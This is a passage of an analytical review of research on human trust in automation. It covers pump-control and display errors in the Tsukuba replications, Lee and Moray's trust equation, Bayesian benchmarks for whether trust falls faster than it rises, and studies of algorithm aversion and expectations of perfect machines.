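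The evidence for the display effect is fairly modest. Lee planned to correct for the number of comparisons, since making several raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. But the reported p-value of 0.04 for the honest display against the variable error is the uncorrected value for a t statistic of 2.40. Correcting for three comparisons would raise it to about 0.13, although the overall test across the three displays would still be significant.

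Lee also gives a Bayes factor of about 11,500 for this comparison, which would be overwhelming evidence. But another comparison in the same nine people has a t statistic of the same size and a Bayes factor of only 1.97. The larger figure was probably calculated as if each person's many ratings came from different people. The best evidence for the display effect is that a second group showed nearly the same fall.

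The claim that display errors are harmless needs the same caution. In the second replication, the average score was 3 points lower with a variable display error than with an accurate display. The difference wasn't significant, but a sample of ten people is too small to rule out a small loss of output or of trust. Operators who adjusted the pump or the heater in response to a wrong figure could well have wasted some milk.

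### Small random errors against large constant ones

In their review, Lee and See conclude that a fault's effect on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size, and that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one. They cite Muir and Moray's study and a later one by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000).

Muir and Moray's ordering fits the claim if their variable errors were also smaller than their constant ones, as at Tsukuba, where the constant control error was about six times the average size of the variable one. Lee and See also point out that trust can grow once operators have a strategy for dealing with a systematic fault.

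The Tsukuba results for control contradict the claim. In both replications, average trust was 4 to 6 points higher with the small random error than with the large constant one. The display results seem to support the claim, because trust was 4 to 5 points lower with a random error than with a constant one. However, Jieun Lee doesn't give the size of the random display error, which may have been larger than the random control error.

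Operators trusted a pump with a slightly varying flow and an accurate display more than one with an exact flow and a random display error. Trust was 84.9 and 74.7 respectively in the first replication, and 85.5 and 77.7 in the second. If the two variations were the same size, both displays would fluctuate around 20 in the same way, and trust should have been similar, as it was for the two pumps that showed 22. Operators may have told the pumps apart by watching the vat or the milk temperature, but many of them had trouble identifying errors at all. A simpler explanation would be that the display error was larger and more noticeable, in which case the low trust might have been due to the size of the error rather than its unpredictability.

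The study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh is also an awkward source for the claim. It concerned managing faults when time is short. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, had already analysed ratings of trust in automation that can change its own level of control and make decisions itself in such situations. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* summarises the work of Moray's group, including the 2000 study, as showing that trust depends strongly on a system's reliability and falls after false diagnoses, whether real or apparent. A wrong diagnosis can be unpredictable, but it doesn't have a size as an error in a flow rate does, so it's hard to compare with a pump that always delivers 10% too much.

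Lee and See also cite the 2000 study for an estimate that trust drops quickly once reliability falls below about 90%. Other studies they cite put the threshold at 70% and 60%, and they conclude that it depends heavily on the system and its setting. These figures measure how often automation fails, so they don't show whether a small random error reduces trust more than a large constant one.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that people tolerate faults they understand. European air traffic controllers came to accept and rely on Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns them when aircraft may get too close, despite its known reliability problems. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* infers that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can see its benefits. The alert example doesn't separate these two conditions, since controllers might put up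 with a very useful tool even if they couldn't predict its errors.

A fairer test would use errors of the same size. One pump could always deliver 22 litres when set to 20, while another delivered 18 or 22 at random, so that only the first pump's error would be predictable. The random errors would still tend to cancel out over a run, so the experimenter would also have to check that the two pumps produced similar amounts of pasteurized milk.

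### Faults that operators missed

Muir and Moray said their operators could detect the errors and the resulting mismatches. The participants at Tsukuba found this much harder. In interviews after the first replication, nine of the twelve said they had been aware of errors, but they couldn't explain how control errors differed from display errors. In the second replication, no participant worked out the pumps' exact flow rates, even though the experimenters asked about errors during the test sessions.

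Lee suggests several reasons. The participants knew that nothing dangerous could happen, and a target score of 80% gave them little incentive to investigate. The numbers on the screen may also have been smaller than in the original. Lee set the default flow to 20 litres a second, following sample values in Muir and Moray's paper, but their picture of the plant shows 80. If the original used 80, a 10% error would have been 8 litres a second there, compared with 2 in Lee's version.

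Missed faults make the averages harder to interpret. An average fall in trust of 4 points, as for constant control errors in the first replication, could mean that everyone lost about 4 points, or that a third of the participants noticed the fault and lost 12 points each while the others lost nothing. In the second case, noticing the fault would have a large effect on trust, but the average would not show this. To find out which happened, researchers would need to compare the ratings of people who noticed a given error with those of people who missed it, ideally with far more than ten participants.

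Operators may also sense that something is wrong without knowing what it is. In the first replication, a variable display error lowered overall trust by 8 points but trust in the display itself by only 4, and the latter effect wasn't significant. In the second, trust in the display fell significantly, by 15 points from 74.8 to 59.6. To check whether the number of runs explained the difference, Lee reanalysed only the first run with each pump in the first replication, but still found no significant effect. Lee therefore attributes the second group's greater sensitivity to their engineering background. Another possibility is that the experimenters' questions about errors prompted them to look more closely at the display.

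An unseen control error can still affect trust through its results. An operator who doesn't realise that the pump is delivering 22 litres may notice that the milk keeps coming back cold, and could blame either the pump or their own handling of the heater. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* reports that whether unreliable automation lowers operators' self-confidence depends on how easily they can tell its effects from their own. In the second replication, participants' confidence in running the pump and the heater did not differ significantly between the faulty and faultless pumps, so there is no clear sign that they blamed themselves.

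## Whether trust falls faster than it rises

In Muir and Moray's first experiment, each pump kept the same properties from run to run. Comparing the pumps therefore shows how much less operators trusted a faulty one, but not how trust changes when a machine that has been working well suddenly fails, or when it starts working again. The common view that trust is hard to build and easy to lose can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

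### Three claims about asymmetry

| Claim | Meaning | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal steps | One failure costs more trust than one success earns | Ratings before and after every event, with successes and failures that are otherwise alike |
| Slow recovery | Trust drops quickly and takes longer to come back | Ratings over many trials after the automation has returned to normal |
| Worst behaviour | Trust follows the worst the automation has done more than its average | Two machines with the same average error but different worst errors |

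Each of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who loses three points of trust after a failure and gains one after each success loses trust faster than they gain it, but three successes restore it, perhaps within minutes. To test the claim about worst behaviour, an experimenter could compare a pump that is always off by 2% with one that is exact in nine runs and off by 20% in the tenth. Both are off by 2% on average, so lower trust in the second pump would suggest that the single bad run counted for more than its share.

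Muir and Moray's first experiment did not directly test any of the three. A pump that delivered 10% too much did so in every run, so it had no successes to weigh against its failures and never returned to normal. Lee and See nevertheless cite the study for the view that a system's worst behaviour tends to shape trust in it. They may have been thinking of the harmless faults that lowered trust, but those do not show whether one bad run outweighs nine good ones.

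Many later experiments can't separate the claims either. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people played two games in which they moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. For half of them, the robot failed during the second game, and the failure lowered their trust. But participants rated their trust only once after each game, so the ratings can't show how much any single event lowered trust or how quickly it recovered.

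### Lee and Moray's faults and their equation

John Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), comes much closer. Participants ran a pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. Faults on trials 26 and 40 made a pump respond inaccurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

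Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give it as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t. P(t) is the plant's performance on that trial, measured as output divided by input, and F(t) represents any fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and A₂ should be negative if faults lower trust. The three φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise. Because performance and faults have separate terms, a fault can lower trust in this model even if it doesn't harm the output.

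Some invented numbers show how trust recovers. Suppose an operator's trust has been steady at 8, φ₁ is 0.6, and a fault lowers trust by 2 points. This example leaves out the other carry-over terms for now. Trust falls to 6 on the trial with the fault. If nothing else goes wrong, the next four ratings are 6.8, 7.3, 7.6 and 7.7, because the operator regains 40% of the remaining loss on each trial.

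The equation treats good and bad surprises in the same way, so the fast fall and slow recovery in this example don't show that trust falls faster than it rises. If one unusually good trial raised trust by 2 points, trust would go from 8 to 10 at once and then drift back to 8 just as gradually. The slow return comes from the operator's memory of the previous trial, and it would occur even if good and bad trials affected trust equally. To show a difference between falling and rising, a researcher would have to find that the speed of change depends on its direction. Lee and See call this hysteresis and suggest that future analyses of trust could look for it.

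The fault's carry-over term can delay the lowest trust rating until the trial after the fault. If the fault subtracted another point on that trial, trust would fall from 6 to 5.8 before it began to recover. According to Lee and See, the largest effect comes immediately and a smaller effect remains over later trials. John Lee likewise reports in his dissertation that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

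Trust partly recovered after temporary faults. Even when a fault continued, trust stopped falling once operators had learned to work around it, which does not fit well with the claim about worst behaviour.

The equation goes back only one trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray had tried adding earlier trials, but these didn't improve the fit. Earlier trials still affect trust, because the previous rating already contains their effects. With φ₁ at 0.6, about 8% of a fault's effect remains five trials later.

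Raeth and Reising extended the history in their model for combat pilots, using a weighted average over several past trials. They also added a term for danger and let the size of a fault take any value from 0 to 100%, where Lee and Moray had used four values. They based these changes on their reading of the literature and meant them for a cockpit demonstration, so the changes aren't evidence that pilots remember faults for longer than plant operators do.

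### What an unbiased learner would do

Even someone with no prejudice against machines that fail would show mild rises and sharp drops in trust, although this pattern can look like prejudice.

Suppose that an operator's trust is an estimate of the chance that the automation will succeed next time. A Beta distribution can represent this estimate. It is a curve showing how plausible the operator finds each possible success rate between 0 and 1, and its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Their starting values reflect what the operator believed at the start. Each success then adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. The operator's trust is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β).

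An operator with α = 18 and β = 2 has a trust of 18/20, or 0.90. A success would raise it to 19/21, or about 0.905, and a failure would lower it to 18/21, or about 0.857. The loss of about 0.043 is nine times the gain of about 0.005, even though each event adds 1 to its count, α for a success and β for a failure.

The general rule follows from the same steps. Write n for α + β and m for the current trust, α/n. Then:

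- A success raises trust by (α + 1)/(n + 1) − α/n, which equals (1 − m)/(n + 1).
- A failure lowers it by α/n − α/(n + 1), which equals m/(n + 1).
- Dividing the loss by the gain leaves m/(1 − m).

| Current trust | Loss from a failure, as a multiple of the gain from a success |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |

When trust is high, a failure should lower it by more than a success raises it. An operator who thinks the machine works nine times out of ten expects nine successes for every failure. If the failure lowered trust by less than the nine successes together raised it, the operator would expect their trust to rise over the next ten trials, and so should have raised it already. This argument applies to anyone whose trust is a consistent estimate of the chance of success on the next trial, whether or not they use a Beta distribution.

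A larger change in trust after failures than after successes therefore shows bias only if the loss is more than m/(1 − m) times the gain, where m is the person's current trust. When trust is below 0.5, an unbiased person should gain more from a success than they lose from a failure.

Lee and Moray's results are hard to interpret for this reason. Someone who starts with α and β both at 1 and then sees 25 successes in a row has a trust of 26/27, or 0.963. Another success would raise it by only 0.001, while a failure would lower it by 0.034, 26 times as much. The same problem affects an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2012), which Yang and colleagues also describe. Participants had about 20 good experiences with an automated aid and one or two bad ones, and their trust fell sharply after the bad ones. Both experiments had few failures and presumably high trust, the conditions under which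 an unbiased learner's gains and losses differ most.

The rule is only a benchmark, because a trust rating isn't necessarily a probability. An operator who marks 90 on a 100-point scale may believe that the machine works 99% of the time, and then the unbiased ratio would be 99 instead of 9. Rating scales also have a maximum, so an operator who marks 97 can go up by at most 3 points, however impressed they are.

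### Ratings after every event

A better test needs many failures as well as successes. Yang and colleagues had 75 people, with an average age of 23, do a memory task with an automated aid. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, did a distracting task, and then completed 40 trials. In each trial they saw two pictures, chose the one they thought they had seen before, saw which one the aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it would be wrong.

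The researchers could then sort the changes in trust by what had happened on each trial:

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.

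Yang and colleagues matched trials that differed only in the aid's recommendation. When the participant was right both times, trust fell 3.7 points after a wrong recommendation and rose 1.2 after a right one, a ratio of about 3.1. When the participant was wrong both times, the figures were 4.2 and 1.6, a ratio of about 2.6. The differences were 0.62 and 0.66 standard deviations, both medium-sized effects. This is good evidence that a wrong recommendation lowers trust more than a right one raises it, and it comes from an experiment in which some participants saw 12 failures in 40 trials.

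It is much weaker evidence of bias. By the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. At a trust level of about 70, near the middle of that range, an unbiased learner would lose about 2.3 times as much trust from a failure as they gain from a success. The observed ratios are a little higher, but the difference is too small to mean much in such a rough calculation.

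Averaging across the groups may also hide differences in bias between them. Judging by final trust, the unbiased ratio would be about 1.3 for people with the worst aid and 4.4 for people with the best. Yet Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the trust adjustments. If the adjustments were the same in every group, people lowered their trust too much after failures when they had the worst aid and too little when they had the best. With 75 people divided among three groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A direct test would compare each gain and loss with the participant's trust just before it.

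Other comparisons in the same experiment show a clearer departure from unbiased learning. When the participant's first choice was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one. The aid was wrong in both cases, and the participant could work that out from the feedback, so someone judging only how often the aid is right should have lost the same amount of trust. Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive a failure that doesn't harm the result. Even so, these failures lowered trust about twice as much as any success raised it.

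A correct recommendation also raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture, by 1.9 points compared with 1.2 when they had first been right. The researchers treat this as a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. The effect could be partly reasonable, since an aid that is right where a person was wrong may have handled a harder case. Wrong recommendations showed a similar pattern, lowering trust by 5.0 points when the participant had first been right and 4.2 when they had first been wrong too, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Lee and See describe a similar result for a car navigation aid, whose errors lowered trust more when drivers were in a familiar city and confident of finding their own way.

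### Giving failures extra weight

The Beta model can include a bias by giving failures and successes different weights. Suppose a success adds 1 to α as before, but a failure adds 3 to β. The operator with α = 18 and β = 2 still gains 0.005 from a success, but a failure now lowers trust from 0.90 to 18/23, or 0.783. The loss is about 25 times the gain instead of nine. For a long history, this ratio is roughly m/(1 − m) times the failure weight divided by the success weight.

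The extra weight also changes where trust ends up. For automation that succeeds with probability r, trust settles at

rwₛ / (rwₛ + (1 − r)w_f)

where wₛ is the weight of a success and w_f the weight of a failure. With equal weights this is simply r, so an operator eventually trusts a 90% reliable machine at 0.90. If failures weigh three times as much, trust settles at 0.75 and stays there, however long the operator works with the machine. A biased learner therefore doesn't just react strongly to failures but goes on underrating the automation.

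Guo and Yang (2020) proposed this model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* and fitted it to the ratings of 39 people. The participants steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones had an automatic threat detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Guo and Yang estimated the two weights separately for each person, and the failure weight was generally larger. This suggests bias, which the raw size of the drops does not, because the model already allows for the larger losses that come with high trust.

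They then tested how well the model predicted trust. For each person, it used the ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, along with what it had learned from the other 38 people. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for another rival. This supports the model as a whole but is little evidence about bias, because the Beta model, unlike Lee and Moray's equation, also keeps trust between 0 and 1 and lets it settle with experience. Guo and Yang credit its success to those two features. Comparing it with a Beta model in which both weights were the same would be a better test of bias.

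As a rough check, trust in the memory experiment ended below the aid's actual reliability in all three groups, with final ratings of about 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. By the formula above, failures would have to weigh between 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as successes to produce these ratings. This estimate assumes that trust had settled after 40 trials and that a rating of 74 means the participant expected the aid to be right 74% of the time, and neither is certain. A moderate bias fits the evidence reasonably well, but so does the possibility that participants weighed failures and successes equally and used the scale cautiously.

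Averages also hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. Some behaved much as the model expects, some gave ratings that swung widely, and a few "disbelievers" reported low trust nearly all the time. Four people almost always gave very low ratings. Their trust had little room to fall and didn't rise, so the question of whether trust falls faster than it rises hardly applies to them.

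Neither experiment can test the claim about worst behaviour, because both treated every event as either a success or a failure. They counted a drone that narrowly failed to detect a threat the same as one that missed an obvious threat.

### Early failures and late ones

The Beta model predicts that a failure lowers trust less as experience accumulates. An operator who has seen 18 successes and 2 failures has a trust of 0.90, and another failure lowers it by 0.043. After 180 successes and 20 failures, trust is also 0.90, but another failure lowers it by only 0.0045 because one event changes a long record very little. Guo and Yang describe this pattern in their data, where most people's trust moved around at first and then steadied.

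In the model, the final level of trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures. Ten failures and ninety successes produce the same level of trust whether the failures come first or last, so the model doesn't predict that early failures do lasting damage.

People don't seem to behave that way. Lee and See report a study by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) in which people trusted and used automation less if it began with low reliability, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. Lee and Moray's equation can't account for this either, because in it the effects of old events fade. With φ₁ at 0.6, less than 1% of a fault's effect would remain after ten trials. Lee and See favour the explanation that people may stop using automation they distrust and so miss its improvement. Alternatively, early experience may affect how people interpret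 what they see later, in which case the weights in the Beta model wouldn't stay fixed.

Given this finding, an operator who has had months of good service from a controller may regain trust in it quickly after a fault, while a new operator who sees the same fault on the first day may take longer.

### How far trust comes back

Trust can rise with use. In the first Tsukuba replication, Jieun Lee found that average trust in pumps with exact control rose from 77.5 after the first run to 81.7 after the fourth. For pumps with a variable control error, it rose from 76.9 to 80.4 over the same runs, with a peak of 82.4 in the third. These gains of about 4 points are as large as the average loss of trust from a constant control error in the same experiment.

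The evidence for the gains is mixed. The comparison between the first and fourth runs with exact control has a Bayes factor of about 22, which is fairly strong, but the other comparisons between runs have values of only around 2. The broader finding that the change over time depended on the type of control has a Bayes factor of 0.01, which is strong evidence against it. The pumps also didn't change between runs, so participants were getting used to a machine rather than regaining trust in one that had failed and been repaired. In the original study, Muir and Moray found little change with experience.

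Driving simulators let researchers study more closely how trust recovers, because the automation can fail once and then work properly again. Jieun Lee used a simulated, partially automated car to compare failures caused by the system's known limits with malfunctions. She expected trust to recover only after the first kind, but concluded that trust lost through a fault can return with further trouble-free driving, and that drivers seemed to care more about whether a risky failure had occurred than about its type. In simulations of more highly automated cars, drivers' trust has also dipped after a harmless malfunction and returned to its earlier level within a few uneventful manoeuvres.

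Trust can recover in this way even if each failure lowers it more than each success raises it. In the memory experiment, when the participant was right, a failure lowered trust by 3.7 points and a success raised it by 1.2, so about three correct recommendations would make up for one mistake. An aid that is right 90% of the time will usually be right three times in a row before it fails again. Trust in a reliable machine can therefore rise over a working day.

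They are harder to reconcile with the claim that trust follows the automation's worst behaviour. If that were strictly true, trust could never return to its earlier level after one bad failure. A weaker version could still be true, and it would fit both the incomplete recovery of trust in Lee and Moray's plant and the lasting effect of a bad start. But the drivers whose trust recovered had experienced only mild simulated malfunctions, and a driver who had been in a crash might well not regain trust so easily.

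### Errors made with confidence

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) extends the study of trust over time to AI systems. Unlike a typical pump, an AI system can present an answer as certain or as a guess, so users can judge both whether the answer was right and whether the confidence was justified.

Even an unbiased user should lose more trust after a confident wrong answer than after a hesitant one. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system's stated confidence is accurate, so that answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. The other 10% is the chance that the system is overconfident and only 70% of those answers are right. A wrong answer is six times as likely from the overconfident system (30% compared with 5%), so after one wrong answer the user should be only 60% sure that the stated confidence is accurate. A correct answer would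 have raised the figure from 90% to 92%.

Now suppose that the system gives the wrong answer with 55% confidence, and that such answers are right 55% of the time if its confidence is accurate and 50% of the time if it isn't. Either system would often be wrong here, so the mistake is weak evidence, and the user should still be 89% sure that the system's confidence is accurate. A mistake made with 95% confidence has a larger effect. It lowers the user's estimate that the next answer given with that confidence will be right from 92.5% to 85%, whereas a correct answer would have raised it to 93.1%. The loss is about 12 times the gain, which matches the ratio m/(1 − m) for a trust m of 0.925. A sharp drop after a confident error is therefore no sign of bias by itself. To tell whether the drop was too large, an experimenter would need to know what the user believed about the system's confidence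 beforehand.

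## Why a small fault can count for so much

A harmless fault can still be a sign of other problems. An operator who asks for 20 litres a second and sees 22 on the screen may have lost no milk, but has some reason to wonder what else is wrong with the pump. Muir and Moray's finding that harmless faults lowered trust therefore doesn't show that their operators were unreasonable. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations, most of which treat the reaction as a mistake, and experiments testing them have had mixed results.

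### A fault as a symptom

The argument for taking a harmless fault seriously is short:

1. A fault is evidence about the mechanism that produced it.
2. The same mechanism will meet harder situations later.
3. So a fault that did no harm can be a reason to expect one that will.

Suppose 2% of a manufacturer's temperature controllers have a defect. Half of the defective ones occasionally show an impossible reading, such as 400 degrees, and so do 1% of the sound ones. The reading has no effect on the milk. Out of 10,000 controllers, 200 are defective, and 100 of those show the odd reading. Of the 9,800 sound ones, 98 show it. An operator who sees the reading has one of these 198 controllers, so the chance that it is defective has risen from 2% to about 50%.

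Whether the reading did any harm would affect this calculation only if harmful oddities were a better sign of a defect than harmless ones.

Suppose defective controllers fail to control the temperature in 20% of sudden steam surges, and sound ones fail in 1%. Before seeing the odd reading, the operator should expect a failure in about 1.4% of surges. After seeing it, the operator should expect one in about 10.6%, even though the controller has not yet failed.

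In the Beta model, one more failure hardly changes a reliability estimate based on a long record. In this example, however, the operator is deciding between two kinds of machine, so a single observation can count for a lot if one kind rarely produces it. Years of good service are reassuring only if a defective controller would probably have failed by now. If there has never been a steam surge, those years are very weak evidence that the controller is sound.

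Each step of the argument can fail, and the conclusion is quite sensitive to the numbers:

| Version of the example | Chance of a defect after the odd reading | Expected trouble in steam surges |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 10.6% |
| 10% of sound controllers also show the reading | 9% | 2.8% |
| 50% of sound controllers also show it | 2% | 1.4% |
| Only 0.1% of controllers are defective | 5% | 1.9% |
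| The defect has no effect in steam surges | 50% | 1.0% |

The case in the last row is like a pump whose only fault is its display. An operator who was sure of this would have no reason to expect the pump to deliver the wrong flow. But the participants at Tsukuba had great trouble telling display errors from control errors, and an operator who can't tell them apart has reason to doubt both the display and the pump's control when a wrong figure appears on the screen.

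Operators seldom know these percentages. A technician who has serviced hundreds of controllers might have a fair idea of how often sound ones misbehave, while a student in a laboratory has to guess. A large loss of trust can be reasonable, then, but this argument doesn't establish that it was in any particular experiment. One test would be to tell some operators that the oddity is common in sound machines and see whether their trust falls less.

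### Expecting a machine to be nearly perfect

Another explanation is that people expect too much of machines. It is associated with Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), who ran three experiments comparing how much nearly 275 students relied on automated aids and on other people in a visual detection task. Researchers now call this idea the perfect automation schema, which combines high expectations of a machine before using it with little forgiveness after it fails.

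High expectations alone can cause a large fall in trust, even in someone who reasons correctly from them. In the controller example, someone who believes that sound machines never go wrong is replacing the 1% with zero, so one odd reading proves to them that the controller is defective. Their mistake is the starting belief, which some experience with sound controllers would correct. Low forgiveness would be a separate mistake, because trust would fall further than the person's own expectations justify.

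Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire to measure the two parts. Later researchers found that answers to its questions were not consistent enough with one another and updated it, so early results based on the original need some caution.

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn (1986) held nearly the opposite view of what people expect. He proposed that people accept that algorithms will make errors but believe that humans can be perfect (described in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*). They would then reject the algorithm because it is certain to err, and keep hoping for a flawless human. Both accounts predict that people will turn away from a machine that makes mistakes, so an experimenter can't distinguish between them by observing that behaviour alone and has to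 ask what people expected beforehand.

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered school mathematics questions correctly. People did not overrate ChatGPT as a whole, since they gave it an 80% chance of being right on average and it answered 82% of the questions correctly. But they were overconfident about many individual questions. They put the chance of a correct answer at exactly 100% in 43% of their predictions for ChatGPT, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen human test-taker, which resembles the perfect automation schema.

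### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known demonstration that mistakes drive people away from a machine. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model, each with the true result. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus in ten further cases, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

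Participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not, although it outperformed people in all five studies. In one task, people's forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Attachment to one's own judgement can't fully explain this, because the result was the same when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

Ordinary learning could account for some of this. People who have never seen the model may assume that it is very accurate, and seeing 15 imperfect forecasts would correct them, whereas they probably already have a rough idea of how well they can guess. The participants who saw both sets of forecasts are harder to excuse. The model's errors gave them good reason to think less of it, but not to choose something worse, and the vast majority of them had seen the model do better than the human. Seeing this still made people less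 willing to choose the model.

A taste for risk might explain the choice. An article from Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that people like the greater variability of human forecasts. They accept a higher chance of a very bad forecast for a higher chance of a very good one. That could be sensible when only near-perfect forecasts earn a reward, provided human forecasts are near-perfect more often.

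Other researchers have found little aversion or none. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports experiments in which participants learned the size of an AI's or a human forecaster's previous error. The aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller, and when both had made the same error, participants did not abandon the AI. The researchers conclude that people were rationally updating their view of which forecaster was more competent. In an experiment with real payments, Germann and Merkle (2023) had people choose between a human and an algorithm to invest for them. The participants had no strong preference and based their choice mainly on returns. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

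People may also judge an algorithm's errors less harshly when they think algorithms normally make the decision. In two studies with 1,199 participants, people judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human errors when told that humans usually made the decision. The difference was much smaller when they were told that algorithms usually made it. If this result generalizes, some of the aversion found in 2015 may fade as algorithms take over more decisions. The aversion would also be weaker for a pump controller than for a machine that selects students, because people don't think of controlling a pump as a human job.

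These results are compatible if people compare the machine with the alternative but sometimes do it badly. The comparison is easy when people see one number summarising each forecaster's error, but when they see fifteen separate forecasts they have to work it out themselves, and they may remember a few bad misses longer than the average.

### Bad events and judgements of ability

The weight of a small fault may have nothing to do with machines. Baumeister and colleagues (2001) argue that bad events generally have stronger psychological effects than equally good ones, though many good events can overcome a single bad one. In a supervisory control task with an aid that identified faults, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that the aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. But an unbiased learner who already trusts the aid should also react more strongly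 to its failures, so this result can't show that people give bad events extra weight.

A general rule that bad events count for more than good ones also conflicts with research on how people judge each other. In the 1980s, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found that people give more weight to bad behaviour when judging character, but often give more weight to successes than failures when judging ability. Someone who steals once looks like a thief because honest people hardly ever steal, whereas paying for something is weak evidence of honesty because thieves usually pay too. Strong chess players sometimes lose, so a loss doesn't show that a player is weak, but someone who beats a grandmaster is almost certainly a strong player.

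On this account, people give more weight to whatever is more informative. Judging competence means judging ability, so we might expect a machine's successes to count for more than its failures. The reports of sharp falls in trust would then need explaining.

Much of the answer is probably in the difficulty of the task. Invented success rates for a skilled and an unskilled person show why:

| | Skilled person succeeds | Unskilled person succeeds | How strongly a success points to skill | How strongly a failure points to lack of skill |
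|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy task** | 99% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| **Hard task** | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

The figures in the last two columns are ratios of probabilities. On the easy task, the unskilled person fails 20% of the time and the skilled one 1%, so a failure is 20 times as likely to come from the unskilled person. A success on the same task is almost no help in telling them apart. On the hard task, a success is more informative than a failure.

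Studies of human ability often involve achievements that are out of reach for most people, but operators usually judge machines on routine jobs that any sound machine should manage. Delivering 20 litres a second on request is one of these jobs, so a failure at it should count for more than a success. But if a machine did something nobody had thought possible, one success could outweigh many failures.

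Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) directly tested how an automated aid's errors on easy tasks affect trust. Participants looked for targets with the aid's help. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. The second experiment also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms. Errors on easy trials made participants mistrust the aid more, consistent with the table.

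Easy errors may lower trust simply because people notice them. People can see that the aid has missed an obvious target, but on a difficult trial they may miss the target too. Other experiments have compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, and the blatant ones put people off more, both with a statistical model and with a language model. To separate the effect of noticing a mistake from the effect of interpreting it, an experimenter would have to point out every mistake, easy or hard, so that only its meaning could differ.

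### Human and automatic partners

The table treats a person and a machine alike, but the same failure may support different conclusions about each. A skilled person can fail an easy task because they are tired or bored. A controller doesn't get tired or bored, so an operator may be quicker to suspect a defect when it makes a mistake. That reasoning is only partly right, because machines can also fail for temporary reasons, such as a loose contact or interference on a cable.

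People also expect each other to learn, and a mistake that someone will correct is weaker evidence about their future performance. Dietvorst and colleagues list earlier suggestions that people avoid algorithms because algorithms can't learn from experience, while human forecasters supposedly can. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that errors can increase trust in an algorithm when people think it can learn from them. An operator is right to expect a fixed controller to repeat an error. When a maker updates its software every month, last month's errors are weaker evidence about the current version, though an update can introduce new ones.

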